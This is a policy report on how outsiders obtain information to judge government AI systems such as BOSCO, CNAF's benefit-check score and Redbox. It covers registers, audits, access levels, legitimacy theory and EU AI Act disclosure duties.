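# How outsiders get the information to judge AI systems used by government

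## Public AI systems, the people who judge them, and the information they need

A public AI system is an AI or other algorithmic system that a public body uses to make, support or prepare its decisions and services, regardless of who built it. Some calculate benefits, while others select files for inspection, match students to university places or help officials write. These systems are far more common than public accounts of their use. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) found AI in at least one area of government in 35 of the 36 countries it surveyed. Only three reported a mandatory list of uses, and another ten kept lists to which agencies contribute voluntarily (Das and Guha, 2026, *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability*).

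An outside party is anyone who is not part of the body that runs the system, such as a person who has lost a benefit, a journalist, a researcher, a member of parliament, an auditor, or a judge. That body or its supplier holds most of the information an outside party would need.

The definition includes systems without machine learning, because these can also wrongly refuse people money. At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, one speaker began a list of public algorithms with the programs that have calculated benefits and taxes for sixty years. Canada's rules on automated decisions also apply to systems ranging from simple rule-based programs to advanced AI. They cover systems that only show an officer a score or a summary, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

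### Three examples

The Spanish government developed BOSCO, a program that electricity companies use to determine whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. The program applies fixed rules, checking whether the applicant meets the conditions set by law. Errors in such a program are easy to define because the law determines the right answer. Civio, a Spanish non-profit, reports in *Towards transparency of automated decisions* that in 2019 it found significant errors that kept eligible people from receiving the discount.

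The French family benefits agency, CNAF, uses a trained model to score every recipient's file each month, and inspectors choose whom to check partly from the resulting ranking. According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the model's target is an overpayment of at least 600 euros that runs for at least six months, whatever its cause, though public debate often treats the result as a fraud score. To build the version in use since January 2026, CNAF used 12,000 randomly selected files that its staff had checked, 18% of which contained such an overpayment.

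The agency then fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical method in which each fact about a file multiplies the odds of an overpayment by a fixed factor. In the larger of its two models, with 17 variables, receiving more than 250 euros a month of in-work benefit multiplies the odds by 2.7 compared with receiving none, and having a student child multiplies them by 1.5. A file with both has about four times the odds of an otherwise identical file with neither. In 2024 the previous version of the score led to 166,000 checks. These were less than 1% of all the agency's checks but 46% of its on-the-spot checks by inspectors, and 7% of the 166,000 ended in a finding of fraud.

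Redbox was a language-model assistant that British civil servants used to summarise and redraft documents with commercial models such as GPT and Claude. It had about 2,000 users in February 2025, according to *Redbox*, the entry that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in the national register that April. The central team retired its code in December 2025. By then the trade department had developed its own version, now called DBT Assist, whose uses include checking the quality of briefings for ministers (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026, *From Redbox to DBT Assist*). Such a tool makes no decisions about citizens, but it may shape what a minister reads before deciding, and an outsider would find that influence much harder to trace than a refusal by BOSCO.

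### Who judges, and what they have to decide

People affected by a decision have to choose whether to accept or challenge it, and an explanation is often not enough for that. Stewart (2026) points out in *Beyond Explanation* that a person told "your risk score was 0.73" may understand the decision but have no way to check the score. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions by public and private organizations. Among the cases with a result, challengers who had obtained some evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and those who had obtained none won 1 of 11. This gap does not measure how much access would have helped the losers, because Stewart coded the cases alone and expects strong selection effects. In borderline cases, he also counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, which moves better-prepared cases into the group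 that mostly won.

Citizens whom a system does not touch have a looser question, namely whether to support or oppose its use.

Elected representatives decide whether the state should run an AI system, under what law and with how much money. They need to know its purpose, cost and overall effects more than the details of any individual case.

Oversight bodies such as audit offices, data protection regulators, equality bodies and courts decide whether a public body has followed the law and spent money properly, so they need a way to verify what that body tells them. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed 20 agencies' AI inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026).

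One document can serve several of these readers if its authors plan for them. According to the Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency, British register entries have two tiers. The first is a short account of what a tool does and why, and the second covers technical specifications, data, risks and procurement.

### The information at stake

Several researchers have listed what a public body ought to reveal. Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido (2023), in *State of the Evidence*, review these lists, including one that the legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman drew up after sending records requests to American governments. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transparency mechanisms for UK public-sector algorithmic decision-making systems* adds questions about cost, builders and the alternatives that officials considered. Together they come to roughly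 this:

- that the system exists, and which body runs it;
- its purpose and its legal basis;
- the data it uses, and the data its builders left out;
- its design: the rules or variables, and the policy choices behind them;
- its measured performance, including errors and the groups on whom they fall;
- the human role: who sees the output, and how free they are to depart from it;
- its cost and its supplier;
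- the route of appeal.

Brauneis and Goodman argued that the public should know enough about an algorithm to approve or disapprove of its performance. They thought a government body could meet this standard without publishing its source code, and that publishing the code alone would not be enough.

Das and Guha separate structural omissions, where a register's form has no field for something, from reporting omissions, where the field exists but is empty. The Redbox entry shows a further problem, which is that a field can be filled in and still leave the reader without an answer. Under "model performance", DSIT wrote that the tool's purpose was to give access to models, not to evaluate them, and that it had passed the team's tests. Under "appeals and review", DSIT described a five-star rating that civil servants could give each response.

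### Six tools

A register, which some governments call an inventory, is a published list of public AI systems with a structured record for each. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, counted 69 active registers worldwide, some created by universities and civil society groups.

An impact assessment describes a system's expected effects, risks and safeguards, and a public body usually writes it before using the system. The most common kind in Europe covers data protection, and CNAF carried one out for its 2026 score. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted in 2020 that British bodies did not typically publish theirs.

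A records request asks for government documents under a freedom of information or access to documents law. La Quadrature du Net (2022), a French digital rights group, used one to ask CNAF for its documents on the scoring algorithm. A government body may refuse a request by citing an exemption, which is a legal ground for withholding information, such as security, trade secrets or privacy.

Court disclosure happens when a judge orders a body to hand over information. The order may follow a refused records request, as when Spain's Supreme Court granted access to BOSCO's source code in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025). It may also come during a dispute about something else, and the judge can then limit who sees the material.

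Audit access is permission or legal power to inspect a system from inside, through its documents, staff, data, code or live operation. The Dutch student finance agency DUO gave outside auditors data and documents by agreement. The auditors found that its algorithm had a discriminatory effect, and the minister apologised in 2024, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). France's national audit court, by contrast, examines the random sample behind CNAF's score as part of certifying the agency's accounts.

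Parliaments can ask written questions, hold hearings and open inquiries. Aurélien Saintoul, a French deputy, sent the minister a written question about CNAF's scoring. A later question in the Assemblée nationale used details from La Quadrature du Net's November 2023 analysis of the source code, including the range of the coefficients.

| Tool | Who starts it | Who receives the information | Can anyone compel it? |
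|---|---|---|---|
| Register | The government, or the body that runs the system | Anyone | Where a law or binding policy demands an entry |
| Impact assessment | The body that plans to use the system | That body and its reviewers; the public only on publication | Law may compel the writing without compelling publication |
| Records request | Usually any person or organisation | The requester, who may publish it | Yes, within the exemptions |
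| Court disclosure | A party to a case | The parties or everyone, as the judge decides | Yes |
| Audit access | The auditor, or the body by invitation | The auditor; others see the report if one appears | Only by auditors with a legal power |
| Parliamentary powers | A member or a committee | Parliament, and usually the public | Depends on the country and the power |

### Four levels of access

What an outsider can conclude depends on what the outsider can examine.

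- **Documents only.** The outsider reads what the body or its supplier wrote about the system, and has to take it on trust or compare it with other papers.
- **Outputs to chosen inputs.** The outsider submits cases and sees the results, for instance by changing one fact about an applicant. Computer scientists call this black-box access. Stewart proposes it as a right for affected people, since it leaves the inner workings secret.
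- **Case data with outcomes.** The outsider receives records of real decisions and of what happened afterwards, and can work out error rates for different groups.
- **The code and model themselves.** The outsider sees how the system reaches its results. The technical term is white-box access.

In 2018 Civio asked for BOSCO's source code, its test cases and a description of its functions. According to Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025), Spain's transparency council granted the description and the test cases. The order to release the code came seven years after the request.

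Black-box testing misses rare failures because an AI system accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the system to pass it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make both points in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and argue that auditors also need access to the model's internals and to related documents and data.

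However, a higher level of access does not always include the information available at lower levels. White-box access typically leaves out the training data, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Code also does not show how people use a system. CNAF acknowledges that a full evaluation of its score needs data from real use, because inspectors look at other information, plan their travel and can depart from the ranked list.

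An experiment gives some idea of the trade-offs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, then measured how well an auditing program could estimate each one's fairness gap. With *f* for the classifier's prediction and *A* for membership of one of two groups, the gap is

|E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 0]|,

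the difference between the average predictions for the two groups. More queries and more computing power improved the estimates more than a view of the classifier's inner layers did. In a second task the auditor had to detect that a developer had swapped the real response to a query for the response to a different input, and there access to the inner layers was decisive. The classifiers were far simpler than a benefits system in use, so the exact rates of exchange will not carry over. The practical lesson is plausible all the same: an auditor who wants to know whether a score falls harder on one group may do better with more cases than with the code, while one who suspects doctored answers needs to look inside.

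### Disclosure by initiative and on request

Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena sort disclosure tools by who initiates them. In proactive disclosure, the government publishes information without being asked, for example in a register. Everyone gets the same information and nobody has to know in advance that a system exists, but the government chooses what to publish and when. In disclosure on request, which includes disclosure by court order, outsiders choose what to ask, but they must first suspect something, then wait for an answer, and they may be refused.

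It can be unclear whether an agency published information on its own initiative or because of outside pressure. CNAF published the source code of its new model on 15 January 2026, after refusing to release the code of the algorithm then in use, according to the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). The Syndicat is a lawyers' union on the side of the campaigners, whose lawsuit against the scoring system had been before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, since October 2024. Five days after the publication, the agency filed a brief that still defended keeping the current version's code secret, according to its opponent La Quadrature du Net (2026). The publication was formally proactive, but the dates don't show how much the lawsuit influenced it.

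### Justified and perceived legitimacy

A public body's use of a system has justified legitimacy if it is rightful by a stated moral or legal standard, and perceived legitimacy if people accept it as rightful. Researchers measure perceived legitimacy through surveys or behaviour. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, call the first normative legitimacy and the second descriptive legitimacy, and complain that writers on automated decisions often confuse the two.

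The public can be wrong about whether an institution deserves its support. Volkswagen and Enron, for example, had good reputations until their misconduct became public. Stone and Mittelstadt think the risk of such mistakes is greater with automated systems because people stop questioning what they use every day, computers seem objective, and private ownership often keeps people from seeing how the systems work. They still think it is useful to measure what the public believes, since a loss of public support can force an institution to change.

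Surveys and experiments give evidence only about perceived legitimacy. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) compared reactions to policy decisions made by politicians, by algorithms, and by politicians choosing among an algorithm's suggestions. Respondents saw the most far-reaching algorithmic arrangements as illegitimate. This finding describes respondents' views, and would hold even if such arrangements were lawful and worked well. The same limit applies to the British government's March 2026 study of its own register, which looked at how well the entries raise public understanding and trust, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. An entry might do very well on trust even if it left out a system's errors.

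Judging justified legitimacy requires a standard as well as facts. For BOSCO, the standard is the law on the discount, and a proven refusal of an eligible household breaches it. The standard for CNAF's score is harder to apply. The agency says its 2026 model serves a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means, which is the legal test for treating groups differently. According to the Syndicat des avocats de France, the French rights defender told the court in October 2025, before that model came into use, that the scoring was discriminatory. Error and inspection rates can inform that dispute, but someone still has to judge what is necessary and appropriate.

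Stone and Mittelstadt separate how someone uses power from who is entitled to hold it. Accuracy, fairness and openness belong to the first question. An audit may show that a score is accurate and treats groups evenly, but not whether anyone with the authority to do so approved the choices a supplier built into it. To judge that, an outsider needs the legal basis, the contract and the record of who decided what.

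## Arguments that legitimate use depends on outside access

Several political theorists hold that a public body may rightfully use an AI system only if people outside it can learn enough to judge that use. This is a claim about justified legitimacy, so it would hold even if the public were happy to know nothing. The usual argument for it runs as follows:

1. A public body with power over people must answer for how it uses that power.
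2. To answer for something is to face a forum, meaning a person or institution that can learn what the body did, question it, pass judgement and bring about consequences.
3. A forum without information about an AI system cannot question or judge the body's use of it.
4. Therefore a public body can rightfully use an AI system only if some forum outside it has access to information about the system.

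Even if legitimate use depends on outside access, a body can grant access and still act wrongly, and access for a single court or audit office might be enough to meet that requirement.

### Power has to be answerable

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Lazar (2022) defines power as one-way control, where A can shape B's prospects, options and beliefs but B cannot do the same to A. Such control exposes B to wrongful interference and places A above B. If A has it over a whole society, that society no longer governs itself. A good purpose may outweigh these objections but does not remove them. Lazar thinks that to remove them, A must also use the power within rules that others can enforce, and must have a right to it. For governments, he assumes this right comes from democratic authorisation.

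Lazar compares authorisation to consent. In his view, consent is doubtful when people do not know what they are consenting to, and they must be able to withdraw it. From this he derives a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of a community must be able to find out whether those who govern them do so legitimately and with authority. In his example, a town uses a computer system to pick 100 special litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. One of them orders you to pick up some litter. The system did choose him, but he cannot show it and you cannot check. Lazar concludes that the town has tried to give the constable authority and failed.

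Lazar rejects the view that good results are enough to make the use of power legitimate. One argument for that view is that most patients would prefer a treatment that works better to one their doctor can explain, and government programs should be no different. Lazar replies that the same reasoning would justify a wise dictator. He adds that patients can rely on clinical trials and usually have good reason to trust their doctors, who want the same outcome as they do. These conditions are often missing in government. If a judge detains a defendant because of a risk score, for example, nobody can learn what the defendant would have done if released.

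This reply is weaker for benefits, where an agency can check a random sample of files, as CNAF did. But patients who take a drug whose mechanism is unknown rely on trials that people other than the manufacturer can examine. By the same standard, someone outside the agency would have to see what its checks found, so even a person who cares only about results has a reason to want some outside access.

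Another objection is that human officials cannot explain their decisions either, since the reasons they give may be rationalisations. Lazar answers that legitimacy does not require knowing what anyone was thinking. An office can show which procedure it followed, what evidence it used and who had the authority to decide, even when the decision involved an algorithm.

It is less clear when a new system needs a new justification. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich sees no special need for one, because governments use AI within systems that are already coercive. Stone and Mittelstadt disagree, arguing that a new relation of power arises whenever different people make the decisions or the old decision-makers gain a different kind of power. Their example is COMPAS, a risk score for American defendants, which gave its developer, Northpointe, influence over pre-trial detention that had previously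 belonged to the state. But they also assume that powers which are already legitimate need no further justification. On that view, an agency that programs a computer to apply an existing rule has less to justify than one that buys a score in which the supplier decided what counts as a risk.

### What a forum must be able to do

The idea of a forum comes from research on public administration. Bovens developed it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) to study the institutions of the European Union. By his definition, an actor is accountable when it is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences may be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity, and they may come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman who exposes a failure often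 has no power to correct it, but parliament can put pressure on the minister.

Publication alone does not meet this definition. Bovens calls open government and freedom of information prerequisites for accountability because they may give forums the information they need. But published information does not necessarily lead to scrutiny by anyone in particular. A public body can invite comments on a register entry without being obliged to answer them.

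Some scholars think that an actor is accountable if it explains itself to a forum and debates with it, even if it could not face consequences. Bovens thinks consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information voluntarily. The argument for access holds under either definition, because even a forum that can only debate needs information about the subject.

Bovens also describes two difficulties that are common with public AI systems. The first, "the problem of many eyes", is that voters, courts, auditors, professional peers and interest groups apply different standards and want different information. The second, "the problem of many hands", is that outsiders struggle to find out who was responsible for what when, for example, a ministry sets the policy, a supplier builds the model and an inspector acts on the result. Lazar therefore wants an audit trail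 that leads from each decision through everyone who authorised it, back to the public.

### Judging without information

The third premise is not quite right as it stands. A court can rule against a public body for failing to explain itself. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, considers an organisation that can say only that a neural network produced its decision, and suggests that we may treat the justification as having failed by default. Lazar makes a similar argument about communities that cannot find out whether their rulers govern legitimately.

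So a forum without information can reject a system, but it has no good grounds to approve one. The premise should be worded that way, and the conclusion still follows, because use is rightful only if an informed forum could approve it. The default also does not protect against a system the forum has never heard of.

How much must the forum know? Lazar does not ask for a detailed technical account of the model. He wants outsiders to be able to learn:

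- which rules the system applies, and whether its builders adapted them to suit the computer;
- what data its builders used, and whether those are proper evidence for the decision;
- whether it treats relevantly similar people alike;
- whether a trivial change in the data, or an equally good model, would have reversed the result;
- which people made which choices, and on whose authority.

Robodebt, an Australian program that sent out thousands of debt notices for supposedly overpaid benefits, shows why outsiders first need to know a system's rules. A class action revealed that the program averaged people's income over time, a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied. Once the rule was known, people could see the problem without advanced computer science. Lazar also thinks that a government must be able to explain any decision on demand but need not explain every one in advance, and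 that an explanation of the whole system is enough for many purposes.

### An invented fraud score

Suppose an agency pays a benefit on 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. A computer scores every claim, and the agency inspects the 5,000 with the highest scores. The inspectors find 1,000 frauds, ten times as many as they would expect from 5,000 random checks. They also visit 4,000 honest claimants. One claimant in five is a single parent, and fraud is as common among single parents as among everyone else.

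| | Single parents | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 400 | 1,600 |
| Claims inspected | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Frauds found | 200 | 800 |
| Honest claimants inspected | 1,800 | 2,200 |
| Share of honest claimants inspected | 9.2% | 2.8% |

The agency could truthfully announce that it catches half of all fraud in both groups without disclosing that an honest single parent is more than three times as likely to face an inspection as another honest claimant.

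A single parent whose payments stop during an inspection needs to know that a score selected her, which facts about her went into it, and where she can appeal. If her employer had reported one month's wages twice, she would recognise the mistake at once, while an outside expert could easily miss it. The table would not help her correct that mistake, but its bottom row would be her main evidence if she wanted to argue that the score discriminates.

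A legislator has to decide whether the agency should use the score at all, and how many inspections it should lead to. Suppose the 2,000 highest-scoring claims contain 600 of the frauds, and raising the number of inspections from 2,000 to 5,000 would catch another 400 but also send inspectors to another 2,600 honest people. The legislator cannot tell from statistics alone whether that is worth it, and needs these figures, the cost of an inspection, the legal basis for the score, and the name of whoever chose 5,000.

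To find out whether the agency's figures are true, an auditor needs the results of checks on a random sample of all claims, along with each claim's score and the claimant's group. Records of past inspections are not enough, because the 1,000 frauds the agency missed are all in claims that nobody inspected. A sample of 5,000 would contain about 100 frauds, about 20 of them by single parents. At 95% confidence, the margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points for the overall fraud rate of 2%, which is good enough, and about 0.9 points for the rate among single parents, which is rather rough. The auditor would also have to confirm that the agency uses the version of the score being tested.

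### Input, throughput and output legitimacy

Political scientists often divide legitimacy by its source. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from the people's say in decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between the two works well, whether people can see into it and take part, and whether those in charge answer for it. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022) argue in *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making* that government algorithms challenge all three.

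To judge the input legitimacy of the invented fraud score, an outsider would need the statute, a record of any debate or consultation, and evidence of who set the number of inspections. To judge its throughput legitimacy, they would need the variables and data, the instructions to inspectors, and figures on appeals and their results. To judge its output legitimacy, they would need the numbers in the table, the cost, and a comparison with random checks.

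Schmidt thinks that strong input can make up for weak output and strong output for weak input, but that good procedure can't make up for weakness in either. If she is right, careful documentation will not make a score legitimate if it finds little fraud and no legislature approved it. Lazar, by contrast, denies that good results can replace authorisation.

Pascal König and Georg Wenzelburger describe a deeper problem in *The legitimacy gap of algorithmic decision-making in the public sector* (2021). An agency with an algorithm can obtain certain outcomes by changing the parameters in advance. According to Prien, in *New article on the legitimacy gap of algorithmic decision-making*, this unsettles the kind of knowledge on which administrative decisions rest, and with it their traditional claim to legitimacy. The fraud score helps illustrate the problem. In an office without a score, the number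 of honest people who face an inspection depends on many separate judgements by officials under a general rule. In the invented agency, one person can largely fix that number by changing a setting. That setting is a policy choice, even though it looks like a technical detail, and it seems to need the same kind of approval as other policy choices.

König and Wenzelburger do not think current proposals for ethical AI can close this gap. They propose that stakeholders help decide whether to adopt a system and how to design it, which they say depends on critical civil society groups, journalism and a public that understands algorithms. This participation comes before the conduct that a forum would judge, so it is not accountability in Bovens's sense. Stakeholders would still need access, but earlier, when the agency may have only test results to show.

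### Which reasons count

Suppose the agency tells the single parent everything, including that it inspects people like her more often because the model found a correlation in old files. She replies that a correlation is no reason to suspect her. They still disagree, even though both have done what accountability requires of them.

Binns thinks such deadlocks are unavoidable, because every algorithmic decision depends on assumptions about what counts as knowledge and as fair. Accountability becomes a formality if the agency's standards always prevail, but if the claimant's do, anyone with unusual standards can block even an accurate and responsible system. He tries to resolve this with public reason, an idea that John Rawls and other political philosophers developed for laws. It requires those who make rules for everyone to justify them by principles that all reasonable people could accept.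 For instance, a Catholic government could not justify a law to atheists by citing the Pope, even if the Pope were right.

Applied to the fraud score, this would rule out some arguments on both sides. The agency could appeal to the protection of public money and to error rates measured by accepted methods, but not to its own faith in machine learning. A claimant who used to escape inspections because of a bias in favour of her group could not complain that the agency had removed that bias.

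Binns argues that public reason is still needed after a democratic parliament has passed laws against discrimination, because legislators cannot foresee everything a particular system will do. He also expects breaches of the law to surface when an agency has to state its system's goals and the limits on how the system pursues them.

Binns does not say which principles all reasonable people share, and philosophers disagree about this. Reasonable people may well differ over whether catching 400 more frauds is worth 2,600 more visits to honest claimants. Stone and Mittelstadt think that public reason has a role but is unlikely to answer many questions about automated decisions, and they are more hopeful about democratic authorisation. Binns does establish that a forum needs the agency's reasons as well as its data, because an outsider who knows the threshold but not why the agency chose it cannot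 tell whether the choice is defensible.

Binns is mainly concerned with the people a decision affects, whereas Lazar holds that governments owe explanations primarily to the whole political community. If an agency correctly stops a fraudulent payment using a method that no one authorised, the fraudster may have no valid complaint, but everyone else does.

### Objections to disclosure

Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, a view close to Brauneis and Goodman's. Most people cannot read code, and experts often cannot predict from the code alone how a program will behave. Readers also have no proof that the agency runs the code it published. When a system learns from data, much of what determines its decisions is not in the code. Writing about public registers, de Troya, Enbergs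 and colleagues similarly argue in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) that code does not explain decisions without the data, which are often too sensitive to publish.

Kroll and colleagues propose cryptography as an alternative. Before it decides any cases, the agency publishes a commitment, a short string computed from its decision rule. Nobody can read the rule from the string, and the agency cannot later change the rule without being caught. After each decision, the agency issues a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone confirm that the result follows from the rule it committed to and the claimant's data, without seeing either.

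This would show that the agency had applied one rule to everybody, which is valuable, but not that the rule was a good one. The invented agency could pass every such test while inspecting honest single parents at three times the rate of others, and somebody would have to open the envelope to find out. The objection therefore defeats the demand that governments always publish code, but not the broader demand for access. This fits the case of BOSCO, where Civio found the program's errors without its code.

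Outsiders may also see much of a system without understanding it. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that an institution can hide what matters in a mass of disclosed material, and that disclosure achieves nothing if no one has the power to act on it. They suggest asking whether to build a system at all when even people with a complete view of it cannot describe its successes and failures.

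Lazar's account of explanation answers part of this. It holds that an explanation succeeds if it gives a particular audience the understanding they need for their purpose, so a claimant can understand enough to contest a double entry in her wage record without understanding the model. Ananny and Crawford seem to be right about the rest, and their point strengthens the case against opaque systems. An agency that cannot make its system understandable to any competent forum cannot meet the condition for rightful use by publishing a lot of information.

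Disclosure may also help people game a system. If the fraud score gave weight to round numbers in expense claims, a fraudster who knew this would avoid them. Lazar accepts that such considerations can sometimes override the demand for explanation, but he adds that an agency can often explain itself to elected representatives instead of to the people it is investigating. For example, he argues that armed forces should explain their use of AI to civilian representatives in a secure setting, but not to an enemy.

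The risk of gaming also depends on what information is released. A claimant can easily change how she rounds her expenses, but not her age or the number of her children. Knowing the share of honest people who face an inspection would not help a fraudster. CNAF evidently considered the risk acceptable for its 2026 model, whose code it published. An agency that cites gaming should therefore have to say which details a fraudster could use, because the risk of gaming does not justify withholding the rest.

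### Registers without accountability

In September 2020 Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their AI systems. The accompanying white paper, *Public AI Registers* (Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio, 2020), presented them as a way to build trust and to put algorithms under the same democratic control as the actions of officials. It described a register as a necessary foundation, but not in itself a solution to the harms of algorithms.

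The philosopher Luciano Floridi praised the two registers for treating AI as a normal public utility. Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, saw this as the danger. They found eight entries across the two registers, mostly for uncontentious uses such as chatbots and parking control, and none for welfare or law enforcement. Amsterdam had registered its own crowd-monitoring experiment, but the register did not cover the police's trials of facial recognition in the same places. The city later removed the crowd-monitoring entry from the register's homepage, and Cath and Jansen could not establish why.

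They call the result "ethics theater", after security theater, in which visible precautions make people feel safe but do little to protect them. They argue that a city can gain acceptance for AI by displaying its harmless uses. Registering a system also presupposes that it should exist, which draws attention away from whether the city needs it.

Cath and Jansen expected that the most sensitive systems would probably be left out of such registers. They were too pessimistic about at least one Dutch municipality, whose register lists 18 systems in use, including one that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. De Troya and colleagues studied that entry with eight municipal employees, ombudsmen and members of civil society groups. Together they identified hazards that the register alone did not reveal, such as wrongful refusals that people would be unable to contest. The group was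 small, but the result supports Cath and Jansen's other criticism, that a city can list a system without becoming accountable for it.

In Bovens's terms, a register may supply a forum with information, but the questions, the judgement and the consequences have to come from elsewhere. This is compatible with the argument that access is necessary for legitimacy, but it means that a register alone does not prove a system is legitimate. A register could even do harm if it made people believe that someone was already overseeing the system, though whether disclosure affects trust in this way has to be tested by experiment.

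### Scrutiny by delegates

Few citizens have the time or training to examine a fraud score. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* (de Laat, 2018) concludes that full transparency for oversight bodies alone is the only feasible option, at least for now, and that governments should not normally extend it to the public. The argument for access is compatible with this conclusion because it requires an informed forum, which need not include every citizen.

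The delegate still needs a way to bring about consequences. Most audit offices and ombudsmen cannot compel a public body to change its conduct, but they report to a minister or parliament that can. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability. According to de Troya and colleagues, Dutch city councils appoint municipal ombudsmen, and the municipality must cooperate with their investigations. Civil society groups have no such authority, so they must persuade someone who does.

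Citizens also have to be able to judge the delegate, or they have only replaced one body they cannot check with another. An auditor whose appointment and mandate are secret is in much the same position as Lazar's litter constable. Citizens can judge an auditor without reading the code, but they need to know who appointed and paid the auditor, what the auditor examined, what the agency withheld, which standard was applied, what the auditor found, and what the agency did about it. If an auditor approves the invented fraud score after seeing only inspected claims, a reader who knows this will also know that the audit could not have detected the missed frauds. The same applies to elected representatives who receive explanations in secret, because voters cannot reward or punish them for how they used the information without learning something about it.

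Delegates such as auditors and ombudsmen cannot take over every task. An auditor may never notice that an employer reported the claimant's wages twice, so the claimant still needs access to the facts about herself. An auditor can calculate that catching 400 more frauds means 2,600 more visits to honest people, but has no mandate to decide whether the public should accept that exchange. That decision belongs in open political debate, so the figures should be public. Citizens can hardly ask an ombudsman to look into a system they do not know exists. Restricting access to delegates, as de Laat proposes, is therefore most plausible for the model itself and for personal case files, and much harder to defend for the system's existence, purpose, legal basis and overall results.

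## What laws and government rules require to be documented and disclosed

Few governments have to tell the public which AI systems they use. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of the 36 countries it surveyed use AI in government, but only Australia, Canada and Estonia have a mandatory central repository of uses.

A mandatory repository can still be closed to the public. Only six countries had an open register: Canada, Estonia, France, Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. All six also had a law or standard specifying what agencies should document. Another five had a law or standard but no open register, and 25 had neither. Fourteen countries required a risk assessment before use, and eleven audited systems afterwards.

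The answers cover 2023 and 2024, and neither Germany nor the United States took part. The count therefore leaves out the American inventories, which a statute requires. It is also too early to reflect the European Union's AI Act, whose main duties for government systems had not yet taken effect in December 2026.

### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, who uses it. A public body that builds its own system is both. Most of the duties concern high-risk systems. The high-risk systems that matter for government are listed in Annex III, which includes systems that public authorities use to decide on benefits, and systems for education, recruitment, policing, migration and the courts.

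A provider may conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Providers cannot use this exception for systems that profile people.

Many public AI systems fall outside these duties, so a system can affect millions of people without the Act requiring anyone to register it. BOSCO applies rules that people wrote, and the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only execute such rules. Redbox was a general writing assistant, which is not on the list. CNAF's score is a less clear case because it profiles benefit recipients, but the agency could argue that the score only selects files for checking and does not decide on anyone's benefit. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition also mention logistic regression, the method CNAF uses, among techniques that can fall outside it.

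### Technical documentation and impact assessments

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation before selling the system or putting it into service. The documentation covers the design, training data and tests, among other things. Authorities use it to check compliance, but the Act gives the public no right to read it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act and lets small and medium-sized companies, and now somewhat larger ones, use a simplified form for this documentation.

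The deployer's main document is the fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies must carry one out before they first use a high-risk system, as must private companies that provide public services. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, it has to describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often the deployer will use it;
- which groups it is likely to affect;
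- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how people will oversee it;
- what the deployer will do if those risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The list does not include alternatives to the system, so a ministry can complete the assessment without asking whether it needs the system. It also does not require the ministry to consult the people affected. The ministry sends the results to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Since the Omnibus, the ministry may answer parts of the assessment by referring to its data protection impact assessment or copying from it. This saves work, but an outsider who obtains only one of the two documents may find the important passages are in the other.

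The Omnibus also affects evidence of discrimination. Finding out whether a score disadvantages an ethnic group usually requires data on who belongs to that group, and data protection law restricts the use of such data. The amended Act allows deployers to use it to detect bias where strictly necessary, but does not require them to check for bias. Other parties may not receive or access the data. An agency could therefore test its own score for ethnic bias under this provision, but a university that wanted to repeat the test would need another legal route to the data.

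### What the public database will contain

The EU AI Act provides for a database that anyone can search. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, a provider must register a high-risk system before putting it on the market or into service, and a public authority must register its own use of the system before that use begins. Private companies that use the same system do not have to register. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, go into national registers instead.

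The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the fields. The provider gives its name, the system's purpose, a "basic and concise description" of the data and operating logic, the countries where the system is available, and the instructions for use. The public authority adds its own name, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of its fundamental rights and data protection assessments.

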